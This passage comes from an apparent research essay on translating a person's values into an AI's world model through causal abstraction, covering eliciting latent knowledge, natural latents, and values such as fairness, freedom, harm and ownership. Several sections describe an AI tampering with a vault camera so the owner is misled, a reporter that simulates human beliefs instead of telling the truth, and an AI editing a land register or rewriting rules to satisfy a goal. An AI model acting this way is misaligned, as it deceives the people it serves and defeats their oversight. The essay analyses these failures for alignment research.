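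Watching the person's choices isn't enough either, because those choices depend only on the person's estimates and give no evidence of how much the person cares about strangers whose happiness they can't affect.

An AI that plans with the person's model therefore repeats the person's mistakes, but if it plans with its own model, the person's utility function may have no inputs. Wentworth asks which functions of the variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the person's latent variables, and what it means for them to correspond. Some latent variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, may correspond to nothing.

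### Using an abstraction map as the correspondence

Causal abstraction suggests a way to define how a person's world model corresponds to an AI's. Let L be the AI's model, H the person's model and U_H the person's utility function. The proposal is to find a map τ under which H is a causal abstraction of L, and then have the AI plan in L using the pullback of U_H along τ, which gives each state of L the utility of the state of H it maps to.

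Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a map of this kind, though without the theory of causal abstraction. They expect each variable in a person's model to be a function of the variables in the AI's. In their example, a person has one variable for where a diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault," "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country." The AI has a variable for what is at each point in space. To translate, one finds the point that holds the diamond and checks which of the person's values covers it.

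The proposal assumes that someone can write down the relevant part of the person's causal model and utility function, and can read the AI's model. It also assumes that the person doesn't care which realization of a coarse state the AI brings about, that a suitable map exists, and that all suitable maps give the same values.

A suitable map exists only if the person's model is roughly correct, because an abstraction has to predict the effects of interventions. Suppose the campaign believes that its advertisement raises the chance of passing from 0.352 to 0.648, but the AI has found that each person votes in favor with probability 0.4 whether or not the advertisement runs. If two or more votes count as a pass, the true chance is 0.352 with or without the advertisement, so the campaign's model is not an abstraction of the AI's.

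Under a stranger map, the campaign's model is an exact transformation of the AI's when the only allowed interventions set the advertisement. Two or more votes count as a pass, except when the advertisement has run, when fewer than two do. With the advertisement, the chance of fewer than two votes is 1 − 0.352 = 0.648, which is the chance of a pass that the campaign expects. But the pullback now gives a defeat the value of a pass whenever the advertisement has run. If the AI had run the advertisement and then became able to fill in ballots, it would fill them in against the proposal.

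Constructive abstraction excludes this map, because whether a pattern counts as a pass must depend only on the ballots. But then no map makes the campaign's model an abstraction, and the AI has no utility function. The sensible solution is to keep the ordinary meaning of "pass" and drop the campaign's belief about advertising. That requires someone to decide which parts of a person's model determine what they mean and which parts are mistakes, and the definitions of abstraction provide no rule for this.

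### Testing a map inside a neural network

If the AI is a neural network, its world model is spread over many numbers. The network turns an input into an output through successive layers of numbers called activations. Experimenters can read and change every activation, so they can test whether a given part of the network plays the role of a particular coarse variable. The usual test is the interchange intervention, which Geiger and colleagues define within their theory of causal abstraction.

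A common example is a puzzle about four objects. The answer is "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A natural algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then checks whether B₁ equals B₂. This algorithm is the coarse model. A researcher might then test the hypothesis that a certain group of activations holds B₁.

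The experimenter runs the network on a base input, say two matching shapes and two different faces, where the correct answer is "no." She then runs it on a source input whose first two shapes differ, and copies the activations that supposedly hold B₁. Finally, she reruns the base input with the copied activations in place. In the algorithm, changing B₁ to "different" means that neither pair matches, so the answer becomes "yes." The test succeeds if the network's answer also changes to "yes." The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of successes over many pairs of inputs.

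Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own group of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that learned the puzzle. Researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for B₁ and B₂ in it, but they found both variables after rotating a layer's activations, which means describing the same numbers along new axes. The method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation until swapping values along the chosen axes changes the network's answers as the algorithm predicts.

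Researchers have since used linear maps such as rotations to look for variables involved in arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment and game playing in larger networks. The same paper cites 2025 results in which variables found this way helped predict how a language model would handle new versions of a task. For example, a model that judges whether a price lies within a range might be given the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

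### Fitting any algorithm to any network

These tests are informative only if it is possible to fail them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task is, under fairly weak assumptions, an abstraction of every network that solves it.

Two of their assumptions show why. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, so a powerful enough map can work out the input from the activations, calculate B₁ and B₂ itself, and record them on separate axes. The second is that every possible answer can result from some setting of each layer's activations, so after a swap the map can convert its records back into activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map carries out the algorithm's steps, and the network doesn't need to carry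 out any of them. The remaining assumptions are that the set of possible inputs is countable, that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and that it gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues fitted flexible maps to networks that did not give the right answers. On the puzzle about four objects, they reached more than 80% accuracy with an untrained network whose weights were still random. They also tested language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana." The algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names appeared. A flexible map reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

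The search did not always succeed. An algorithm that copied the first object stayed at about 50% accuracy even with flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, since the network's activations seemed to contain the object's identity.

The result resembles older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. For an AI that plans with a pullback, it would mean that an unrestricted search can find a person's model in a network that represents nothing like it. The pullback would then give the network's states values unrelated to what the person wants, as in the map that counts defeats as passes.

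### Simple maps and new cases

One reply is to allow only simple maps, and the experiments give this some support. In the largest language model, a flexible map was almost perfect throughout training, even before the model started to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of a linear map rose with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end. Linear maps were therefore much better at distinguishing a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

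But it is uncertain how complex a map should be allowed to be. Some small recurrent networks store sequences of symbols in a way that no linear map can recover. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, but most searches have looked only for variables stored linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that they too can perform part of the computation. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They note that researchers had the same argument about probes, small classifiers trained to read information from networks, and never settled it.

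The other main reply is to test the map on cases unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. It had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so testing on those alone would have missed the failure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives the example of a child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If she can tell apart arrows that point up or down but can't solve the puzzle with them, the algorithm did not describe her ability.

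The paper accepts that even a contrived map meets a minimal definition of carrying out an algorithm, because it gives an experimenter real control over the network's answers. But it argues that not every such map is a good explanation, since we usually want to predict what the system will do in new circumstances. An AI that searches for the best plan needs such predictions even more, because a map that has memorized the tested cases could assign any value to an untested state.

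### Reporting the truth or the person's beliefs

A simple map that passes tests on new cases can still be wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each plan and chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would look good only because they tamper with the camera. The researchers want to train a "reporter," an added part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

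A *direct translator* computes each variable of the person's model from the AI's variables, as in the example of the diamond's location. A *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the AI's actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people can judge the situation correctly, which are the cases where researchers have reliable training data. If the people who label the data make a mistake, training favors the simulator, because the simulator makes the same mistake.

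A small example shows how each would affect the AI's plans. Suppose a thief takes the diamond one time in ten. A guard would prevent this and costs 5. Tampering with the camera so that it always shows a diamond costs 1. The owner values having the diamond at 100.

| Action | Chance that the diamond is there | Expected utility by direct translation | Expected utility by simulating the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
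| Do nothing | 0.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Hire the guard | 1 | 95 | 95 |
| Tamper with the camera | 0.9 | 89 | 99 |

With the direct translator, the AI hires the guard. With the simulator, it tampers with the camera.

Requiring the owner's model to be a causal abstraction can make matters worse. Suppose the owner believes that the camera is always right and that the only possible intervention is to secure the diamond. Tampering leaves a 10% chance of an empty vault with a diamond on the screen. The owner's model never produces this combination, so it is not an abstraction under direct translation. Under a map that simulates the owner instead, tampering has the same result as securing the diamond, and the owner's model correctly predicts the outcome of all three actions. The requirement therefore rules out direct translation and selects the map that misleads her.

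If the owner's model includes the possibility that someone alters the picture, direct translation passes the test because it can map tampering to that possibility. Simulation fails because it never produces a state in which the vault is empty but the screen shows a diamond. This is a strong reason to include in a person's model the ways their own observations could mislead them. But an AI might find a form of tampering that nobody has thought to include.

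Limiting complexity doesn't reliably help either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, and describes a reporter that would earn this reward without being truthful. It uses the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the video, so its answers vary but have no connection with the truth. When simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the AI's model, this reporter is also simpler and faster than the direct translator, so a preference for simple maps would select it.

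Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible counterexample. They argue that none of the richer data sets and penalties they considered meets this standard, though some of them might usually work.

### Translation as a linear map

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the difference between what is true and what a person believes to learn the person's values. They describe each course of events ξ by a list of numbers λ(ξ), one for the strength of each feature the person cares about. The person's values are a list of weights R, one per feature, and the value of ξ is the weighted sum R · λ(ξ).

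The AI has its own, usually longer, list of features λ̂(ξ). A *linear ontology translation* is a matrix Ψ such that λ(ξ) = Ψλ̂(ξ) for every possible ξ. The value of ξ is then

R · Ψλ̂(ξ) = (ΨᵀR) · λ̂(ξ),

so the weights ΨᵀR on the AI's features give the same values as the weights R on the person's. This is the pullback for linear maps. The party organizer's goal translates easily in this way, because the number of votes is the sum of the ballots, and each ballot gets a weight of 1. The campaign's goal does not, because whether a proposal passes is not a weighted sum of the ballots. It would translate only if the AI's features already included one for passing.

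When a person gives feedback on an observation o, they respond to the features they believe are present, ε(o), so their score is R · ε(o). In a case Lang and Forré cite, people watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Someone who knew about this mistaken belief could infer that the reward was meant for grasping.

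They illustrate the benefit with a reviewer of computer code. Suppose she values working code at 3 and a security flaw at −5, and she reviews two working programs with the same flaw. She misses the flaw in the first program, which she scores 3, and notices it in the second, which she scores −2. Someone who knows what she believed about each program can subtract 3 from −2 to find that she values a flaw at −5, but someone who assumed she saw the flaw in both could not explain the different scores. If she never noticed a flaw in any program, her scores would be equally consistent with liking flaws.

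In general, Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the values of all courses of events if every true list of features is a weighted sum of lists the person believed in response to observations. The person can make many mistakes, as long as they sometimes recognize each kind of problem.

The AI's features can replace the person's if some matrix converts the AI's features into the person's, and the AI's account of the person's beliefs into the beliefs themselves. We don't need to find this matrix. If the feedback determines the values, any weights on the AI's features that reproduce the feedback give the right values, even if several sets of weights fit.

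Lang and Forré point to sparse autoencoders as evidence that such translations exist, since these convert language models' activations into features that people can interpret. The hard part is getting the AI's account of the person's beliefs. They suggest prompting a model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it, and call this the most speculative part of their proposal. The paper has no experiments.

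### Natural latents

Instead of searching for a translation, one could ask which concepts are certain to have one. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who can stand for a person and an AI. They make the same predictions about two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables, each of which must account for all of the statistical dependence between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

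They prove that Alice has this guarantee exactly when her latent variable Λ meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ tell us nothing more about each other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

They call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions of a container. We can learn the temperature by measuring either region, and once we know it, the detailed state of one region gives us almost no information about the other.

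The guarantee holds because X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, and Bob's variable has to account for everything they share, so it must determine Λ too. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially accounts for its own connection with the other. Alice's variable is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

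The result also holds approximately. In one of their examples, a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Either batch is nearly enough to determine which side came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that side. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average of at most about 0.12 bits.

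A natural latent does not always exist. An exact one requires some quantity that X₁ and X₂ each determine, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent once we know it. In the earlier example, each person votes in favor with probability 0.4 in some towns and 0.1 in the hostile ones. The type of town explains why two people's ballots are correlated, but one ballot does not reveal the type. Every combination of two ballots is possible, so the only quantity that both ballots determine is a constant, which cannot explain the correlation. With 1,000 ballots from each half of a town, each half would contain about 400 votes in favor, or about 100 if the town is hostile. Either half would then almost certainly reveal the type of town, so the type would be almost exactly a natural latent.

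This limits what the theorem guarantees about values. The sister cares about a single ballot, which no other ballot reveals. A patient's pain under an anesthetic that erases memory may leave no trace in later events. An AI may still have variables for the ballot and the pain, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that a translation exists, and people still have to find it.

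Both conditions also concern probabilities, not interventions, so an AI's own actions can remove the guarantee. Suppose two cameras watch the vault. If nobody tampers with them, whether the diamond is there is a natural latent over the two videos. If the AI starts altering both videos together, each video still reveals what the other shows but not whether the diamond is there, so the guarantee covers only what appears on the screens.

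## Values that do not fit a map between variables

The method works well for a diamond in a vault because every fine-grained state determines the diamond's location, and the owner cares only about that location. The pullback assumes that some arrangement of the fine-grained variables makes up the valued thing, and that a single complete state, over a list of variables fixed in advance, contains everything that affects its value. Several common kinds of value violate one of these assumptions.

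### Things that do not exist

*The Pointers Problem* gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An accurate model of the world contains no ghosts, so the abstraction map has no fine states to send to the coarse states "the ghosts are happy" and "the ghosts are unhappy".

The simplest repair adds a third value, "no ghosts," to the coarse variable and maps every fine state to it. The person then has to say how good that value is. If the ghosts' happiness is a separate term in her utility, her answer doesn't affect her choices, because it adds the same constant to every option. Her answer matters if the ghosts affect how she values something else. Suppose living in her family's old house is worth 10 to her if its ghost is happy and −10 if it isn't. Whether she should move out depends on what the house is worth to her without a ghost, which she may never have considered.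 She also has to accept that there are no ghosts. If she won't, an AI working for her must either override her belief or plan with a false model.

A search for a map might also match the ghost to something that isn't a ghost. Suppose she believes that the ghost bangs on the pipes when it is unhappy, and that it dislikes heat. Turning down the heating does stop the banging, because the pipes expand less. If the map sends "the pipes are quiet" to "the ghost is happy," her model correctly predicts the effect of turning down the heating and passes the causal test. An AI could then meet her goal by padding the pipes. Wentworth distinguishes whether a latent variable corresponds to anything from what it corresponds to. Using the causal test here to decide what the ghost corresponds to assumes that it corresponds to something.

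### How an outcome came about

A chess player may want to win a match fairly. The final score can be the same whether or not a computer helped her, so a map that keeps only the score gives a fair win and an assisted win the same value.

According to *Valuing Processes* (2007), conventional economic theory has the same limitation, since it assumes that people care only about final outcomes. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* lists some desires that such theories tend to ignore, including the desires to have learned Latin as a child, to have discovered the incompleteness theorems and to be paid as much as one deserves.

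Causal models handle history better than many frameworks because a complete state includes the values of earlier variables. Values that depend on history are hard to represent when the map, or the fine model itself, keeps only the latest moment. In reinforcement learning, the standard reward depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) asks whether rewards based on history would require changing the states as well.

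For the chess player, one added variable is enough. Let Cₜ be 1 if she cheats in game t, and let Fₜ be 1 if she has not cheated in any game so far. Starting from F₀ = 1, the equation is

Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ × (1 − Cₜ).

Suppose a fair win is worth 10, any other result is worth 0, and she wins with probability 0.5 if she plays fairly and 0.9 if she cheats. A model that contains only the result gives cheating an expected utility of 9 and fair play 5. Adding F₅ lowers the expected utility of cheating to 0 and leaves fair play at 5.

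For the repair to work, any two histories the map merges must predict the same future and have the same value after every possible continuation. F meets this condition because nothing the player does later can undo the cheating. If each game in which she cheated lowered the value of the win by 2, the map would have to keep the number of such games, which has six possible values. If it mattered which games they were, the map would have to keep all 32 patterns. How much the map must keep therefore depends on how much of the past the person cares about.

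*Valuing Processes* also argues that people often value a process neither as a means nor for its own sake. Its value may depend on what the process is for and yet come from something else, such as what it symbolizes or gives evidence of. Fair play may be an example. It would be pointless without a match to decide, but part of its worth is that a fair win is evidence of skill. The utility function then can't have separate terms for fairness and winning. It has to be something like 10 × R × F, where R is 1 for a win and F represents fairness. Vassend's condition permits this because fair play is among the causes of the win. He notes that a strict consequentialist would probably object that once a state has occurred, its history is irrelevant to its value.

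### What could have happened

Someone who gets what she chooses may still lack freedom. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) compares three accounts of what makes a choice unfree. For Thomas Hobbes, a choice is unfree only if something blocks the option the person prefers. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison, and held that every option must be open, including those the person doesn't prefer. Pettit adds that a free choice also requires that nobody else has the power to close an option. If someone could close options at will but happens to leave them open, people choose as they wish only because that person lets them.

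Let A be 1 if a woman tries to enter a meeting, K be 1 if the doorkeeper wants to keep her out, and S be 1 if she gets in. The table adds a case in which an overeager helper will carry her in whether or not she wants to enter.

| Situation | Equation for S | Actual values of A, K, S | Does S match A whatever A and K are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doorkeeper has no power | S = A | 1, 0, 1 | yes |
| The doorkeeper could shut the door | S = A × (1 − K) | 1, 0, 1 | no |
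| The helper will carry her in | S = 1 | 1, 0, 1 | no |

The three rows have different equations but the same actual state, so no utility function of A, K and S can rank the first row above the others. The third row matters for an AI that acts for people, because setting S to 1 by intervention guarantees the result the woman wants but takes away her freedom.

One repair adds a variable D, which is 1 if the doorkeeper has power over the door. The equation becomes S = A × (1 − DK), and the utility can be 10S − 4D. Freedom is now a fact about the state. But D covers only the kind of power that someone thought to include. It omits the helper and an employer who would fire the woman for attending, a kind of penalty that Pettit also counts as a hindrance.

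Giving fixed scores to the existing states takes less work but is less reliable. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers the instruction that a robot should always be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. In any single environment, an ordinary reward function can rank ways of acting just as this instruction does, for example by penalizing states with no route back. But if someone installs a door that locks behind the robot, the list of penalized states becomes wrong. The paper proves that no single reward function can match the instruction's ranking in every environment, unless the instruction doesn't really depend on what is possible.

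The other repair defines utility over whole causal models. Let F(M) be 1 if, in every context of model M, setting A to a and K to k makes S equal a, for every choice of a and k. In the woman's case, the utility of context e in model M could be

W(M, e) = 10 × S(e) + 4 × F(M).

The first row then gets 14 and the other two get 10. The condition follows Pettit's requirement that a person be able to choose as she wishes regardless of what she or anyone else prefers. An agent can still calculate the expected utility of an intervention by applying it to the model and averaging W over contexts.

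The pullback now has to evaluate a fine model through its coarse model, so the coarse model must be correct about everything F depends on. The allowed interventions must therefore include those that set K to 1, even if the AI can't perform them and the doorkeeper will never want to shut the door. Until now, the allowed interventions mostly reflected what somebody could do, but here they must also include whatever the value refers to. If the AI can change the equations, for example by giving the doorkeeper a key, the coarse model has to change to match.

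Someone also has to decide whose power counts. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* discusses a case by the philosopher Gerald Gaus, in which a former Soviet general keeps a battery of working nuclear missiles as a hobby throughout the 1990s. Pettit's theory seems to imply that Gaus became freer when the general gave up the missiles, although Gaus had never heard of him. Pettit responds by counting powers that people already have, however unlikely they are to use them, and powers they might acquire only if they are likely enough to acquire them.

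The article accepts that the general reduces other people's freedom, and takes this as evidence of a gap in the institutions that should protect them. It limits the theory to intentional interference that bears on people's status as citizens, in possible worlds fairly similar to the actual one. Calculating F(M) requires a political judgment about how wide that range should be.

### What would have happened to the same person

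A map must preserve still more to capture harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so the recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rates are equal, but under the second treatment 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all patients are killed who would have lived without it, while the first treatment kills no one. According to the paper, doctors systematically favor the first.

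Their definition of harm compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action, here no treatment, and counts only cases where the default would have been better. They subtract this harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the ordinary utility. If recovery is worth 1 and λ is 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7. The harm term depends on the causal model, so this is again a utility over models. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also builds value into the model by adding a utility for each outcome and a default utility.

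An exact transformation is not enough to preserve such a value; the map has to be what Lorenz and Tull call a counterfactual abstraction. As with the count model with contrarian voters, a coarse model can get every recovery rate right and still be wrong about which patients would have lived anyway. *Neural Causal Abstractions* notes that, in general, the effects of interventions don't determine what would have happened otherwise.

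Evidence of such harm is hard to get because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. From the death rates alone, either treatment could harm anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients, since the 20% who die after treatment might all have died without it, or all have lived. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) discusses an alternative called interventionist harm, which compares average utility across a population and so doesn't require knowing what would have happened to each patient. By that measure neither treatment does harm, since both raise the recovery rate from 50% to 80%, but the measure can be calculated only because it ignores the distinction the doctors cared about.

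### One particular thing and its copy

An owner might value an original painting at 100 and a copy at 1, even if no test could tell the two apart. Methods that group states by their effects would merge "original in the museum, copy in storage" with the reverse, since swapping the two paintings changes nothing that happens afterward.

Whether a finer model helps depends on how it describes objects. If it numbers them, the owner's utility function can refer to object 1. If it records only what kind of object is at each place, the swap leaves the fine state unchanged, so her preference is not a function of fine states. A particle-level model doesn't help, because physicists count two arrangements that differ only by a swap of two electrons as one state.

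An AI that treats the original painting and a perfect copy as the same would act badly on the owner's behalf. Suppose a flood threatens the museum. Moving the original to dry storage costs 5, while making another perfect copy there and abandoning the original costs 2. Both options put a painting with the right properties in storage, so the AI chooses the cheaper one and abandons the original.

The obvious repair is to define the value by the painting's history. The original is then the object with a continuous path back to the painter's studio, and the map can keep a variable for that, as it kept F for the chess match. But the fine model then has to cover the painting's whole past, and the owner has to say how much new canvas and paint a restorer could add before the painting stopped being the original. The variable also has no effects of its own. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that a modeler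 can drop such variables and still have an exact transformation, so the causal test gives no reason to keep the variable the owner cares about.

Attachment to a particular person is often easier to represent. The third voter's sister wants him to vote in favor, and a vote in favor from someone else with the same opinions would not satisfy her. The fine model already has a separate variable for each voter, so her goal depends only on her brother's variable.

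### Populations of different sizes

An intervention can change the values of a model's variables but not which variables the model has. Yet some choices, such as whether to have a child or build a new town, determine who will exist.

Suppose two people each have a welfare of 8, and a third person, who may never exist, would have a welfare of 5. A model with two welfare variables cannot represent the third person's welfare, and a model with three has no value for the third variable if that person never exists. We can add the value "absent," but then we have to decide how absence affects the utility function's output.

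| How the population is valued | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 16 | 21 |
| Average welfare | 8 | 7 |
| Total of each person's welfare above 6 | 4 | 3 |

In the first row, an absent person counts the same as someone with a welfare of 0, and in the last row, the same as someone with a welfare of 6. These choices lead to different conclusions about whether the third person should exist, and nothing about the variables favors either one.

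The list must also include everyone who might exist under any allowed intervention, which could be a very large number of people for a policy that lasts a century. A more compact coarse model counts the people at each level of welfare, and all three rows of the table can be calculated from these counts. But the counts don't identify individuals, so they are not enough for a parent who cares about her own child in particular, or for someone who gives weight only to people who will exist whatever she decides.

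Vassend's framework defines utility for different sets of variables on a common scale, so it can compare (8, 8) with (8, 8, 5). But omitting a person's variable there means that the assessment leaves it out, not that the person doesn't exist. *The Pointers Problem* suggests another way to avoid a fixed list of variables. A person's model can work like a computer program that builds each part only when it is needed for a calculation. She can then care about people she will never think of, because to choose well she needs to know only how her utility changes with the variables her actions affect. Such a model has a rule for generating variables instead of a list. Beckers and Halpern's definitions compare two lists, so they would need to be extended to compare two rules.

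### Statuses that rules create

Being married, holding office and owning a house are statuses that exist because of rules. Anyone who meets a rule's conditions has the status, whatever its effects. The result of the three-person vote is also a status of this kind, since two votes are enough only because of the voting rule, and the map from ballots to "pass" is that rule written as a function.

Two states can have the same effects but differ in status. Suppose two couples live in the same way, and their families and the tax office treat both as married. The registrar at the second wedding had let his license lapse, and the law requires a valid one, so the second couple is not legally married. Nobody ever finds out, and everything that happens afterward is the same for both couples. A method that groups states by their effects would treat the two cases as the same, but someone who wants to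 be married, and not merely to be treated as married, would care about the difference.

Ownership raises the same problem. An AI might have the goal of making sure Anna owns a house. If it has learned that "owner" means whoever the land register names, it could meet that goal by editing the register. In Robert Nozick's theory of property, people are entitled to what they justly acquired from unowned things or received through a just transfer. Whether Anna owns the house then depends on the whole chain of earlier owners, and the current register is only evidence about that chain.

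We can repair the map by applying the rules to the full history. That gives the right values for Anna and the second couple, but it can make the causal model wrong. The tax office acts on its records, not on legal status, so an equation in which being married determines a couple's taxes is wrong for the second couple. Rules also refer to other statuses. For example, a registrar's power depends on the authority that licensed him, so the map may have to follow a long chain of statuses.

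Rules can also change, so the fine model needs a variable for the rules in force. But an AI whose goal is for Anna to hold an office could then achieve it by rewriting the rules so that she already holds it. Someone has to specify whether Anna wants the office as the present rules define it or under whatever rules are in force.

### Adding variables until the value fits

Most of these repairs add something to the model, which suggests the general reply that any value is a function of variables once there are enough of them. Economists make a version of this argument. A guest might take an apple when two are left in the bowl but take nothing when only one is left. If the possible outcomes are "apple" and "nothing," her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who chooses one thing over another never chooses the other when both are available. If "taking the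 last apple" is a separate outcome, the conflict disappears. *Valuing Processes* shows that preferences that depend on processes can satisfy the axiom if certain separability conditions hold.

With enough redescription of outcomes, no choice could count as inconsistent. Restricting the descriptions also has a drawback. *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* argues that certain principles are central to consequentialism but exclude fairness, guilt, disappointment and regret from deliberation, and concludes that these principles are unacceptable as requirements of rationality.

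Variables added to a causal model also have to be compatible with the ones already there. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) point out that a standard model can't contain LDL, HDL and total cholesterol together, because one could then set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, even though LDL and HDL alone add up to 190. A vote model that contained both the ballots and the result would have the same problem. Beckers et al. solve it by adding constraints that specify which combinations of values are possible.

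Constraints require a new kind of intervention. In one of their examples, a model contains the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and an outside factor keeps it at 35°C. Setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104 then leaves the model without a solution, because the Celsius variable stays at 35 and the two temperatures must agree. Disconnecting the Celsius variable from its equation first lets it become 40. The enlarged model is then coherent, but it is no longer the kind of causal model that the definitions of abstraction compare. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up causal graphs, as described earlier.

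An enlarged model may also stop being much coarser than the fine one. Suppose the fine model of the vote records the three ballots and whether each voter marked their own, giving it 64 states. For a campaign that wants an honest pass, the coarse model must record the result and whether all the ballots are genuine.

| Whose values the coarse model can express | Coarse states |
|---|---|
| The campaign | 4 |
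| The campaign and voter 3's sister | 8 |
| Those two and voter 1's relative | 12 |
| Those three and the party organizer | 16 |

The last model keeps every pattern of votes and merges only the different ways some ballots could be forged. It is still an abstraction, but someone who cares which ballot was forged would need a larger one. The added variables also overlap, since voter 3's ballot helps determine the result, so a constructive abstraction would have to treat them as a single variable.

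In the extreme case of this reply, the coarse model contains only the advertisement and a variable Y, whose value is the utility of the fine state. Utility is then constant on every fiber. If Y has the right probabilities with and without the advertisement, and those are the only allowed interventions, the model is an exact transformation. Any value that is a function of the fine states can pass the test in this way. But writing down the map requires knowing the utility of every fine state, which is what the person was trying to find. Kinney and Watson's grouping method has the same problem.

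Adding a variable therefore helps only if people can say how it depends on the fine states without first working out what each state is worth. The chess player can do this because the rules of chess define cheating, and the sister can do it by naming a ballot. The owner of a much-restored painting can do it for most of the painting's history, but not for the restorations that make her doubt whether it is still the original.
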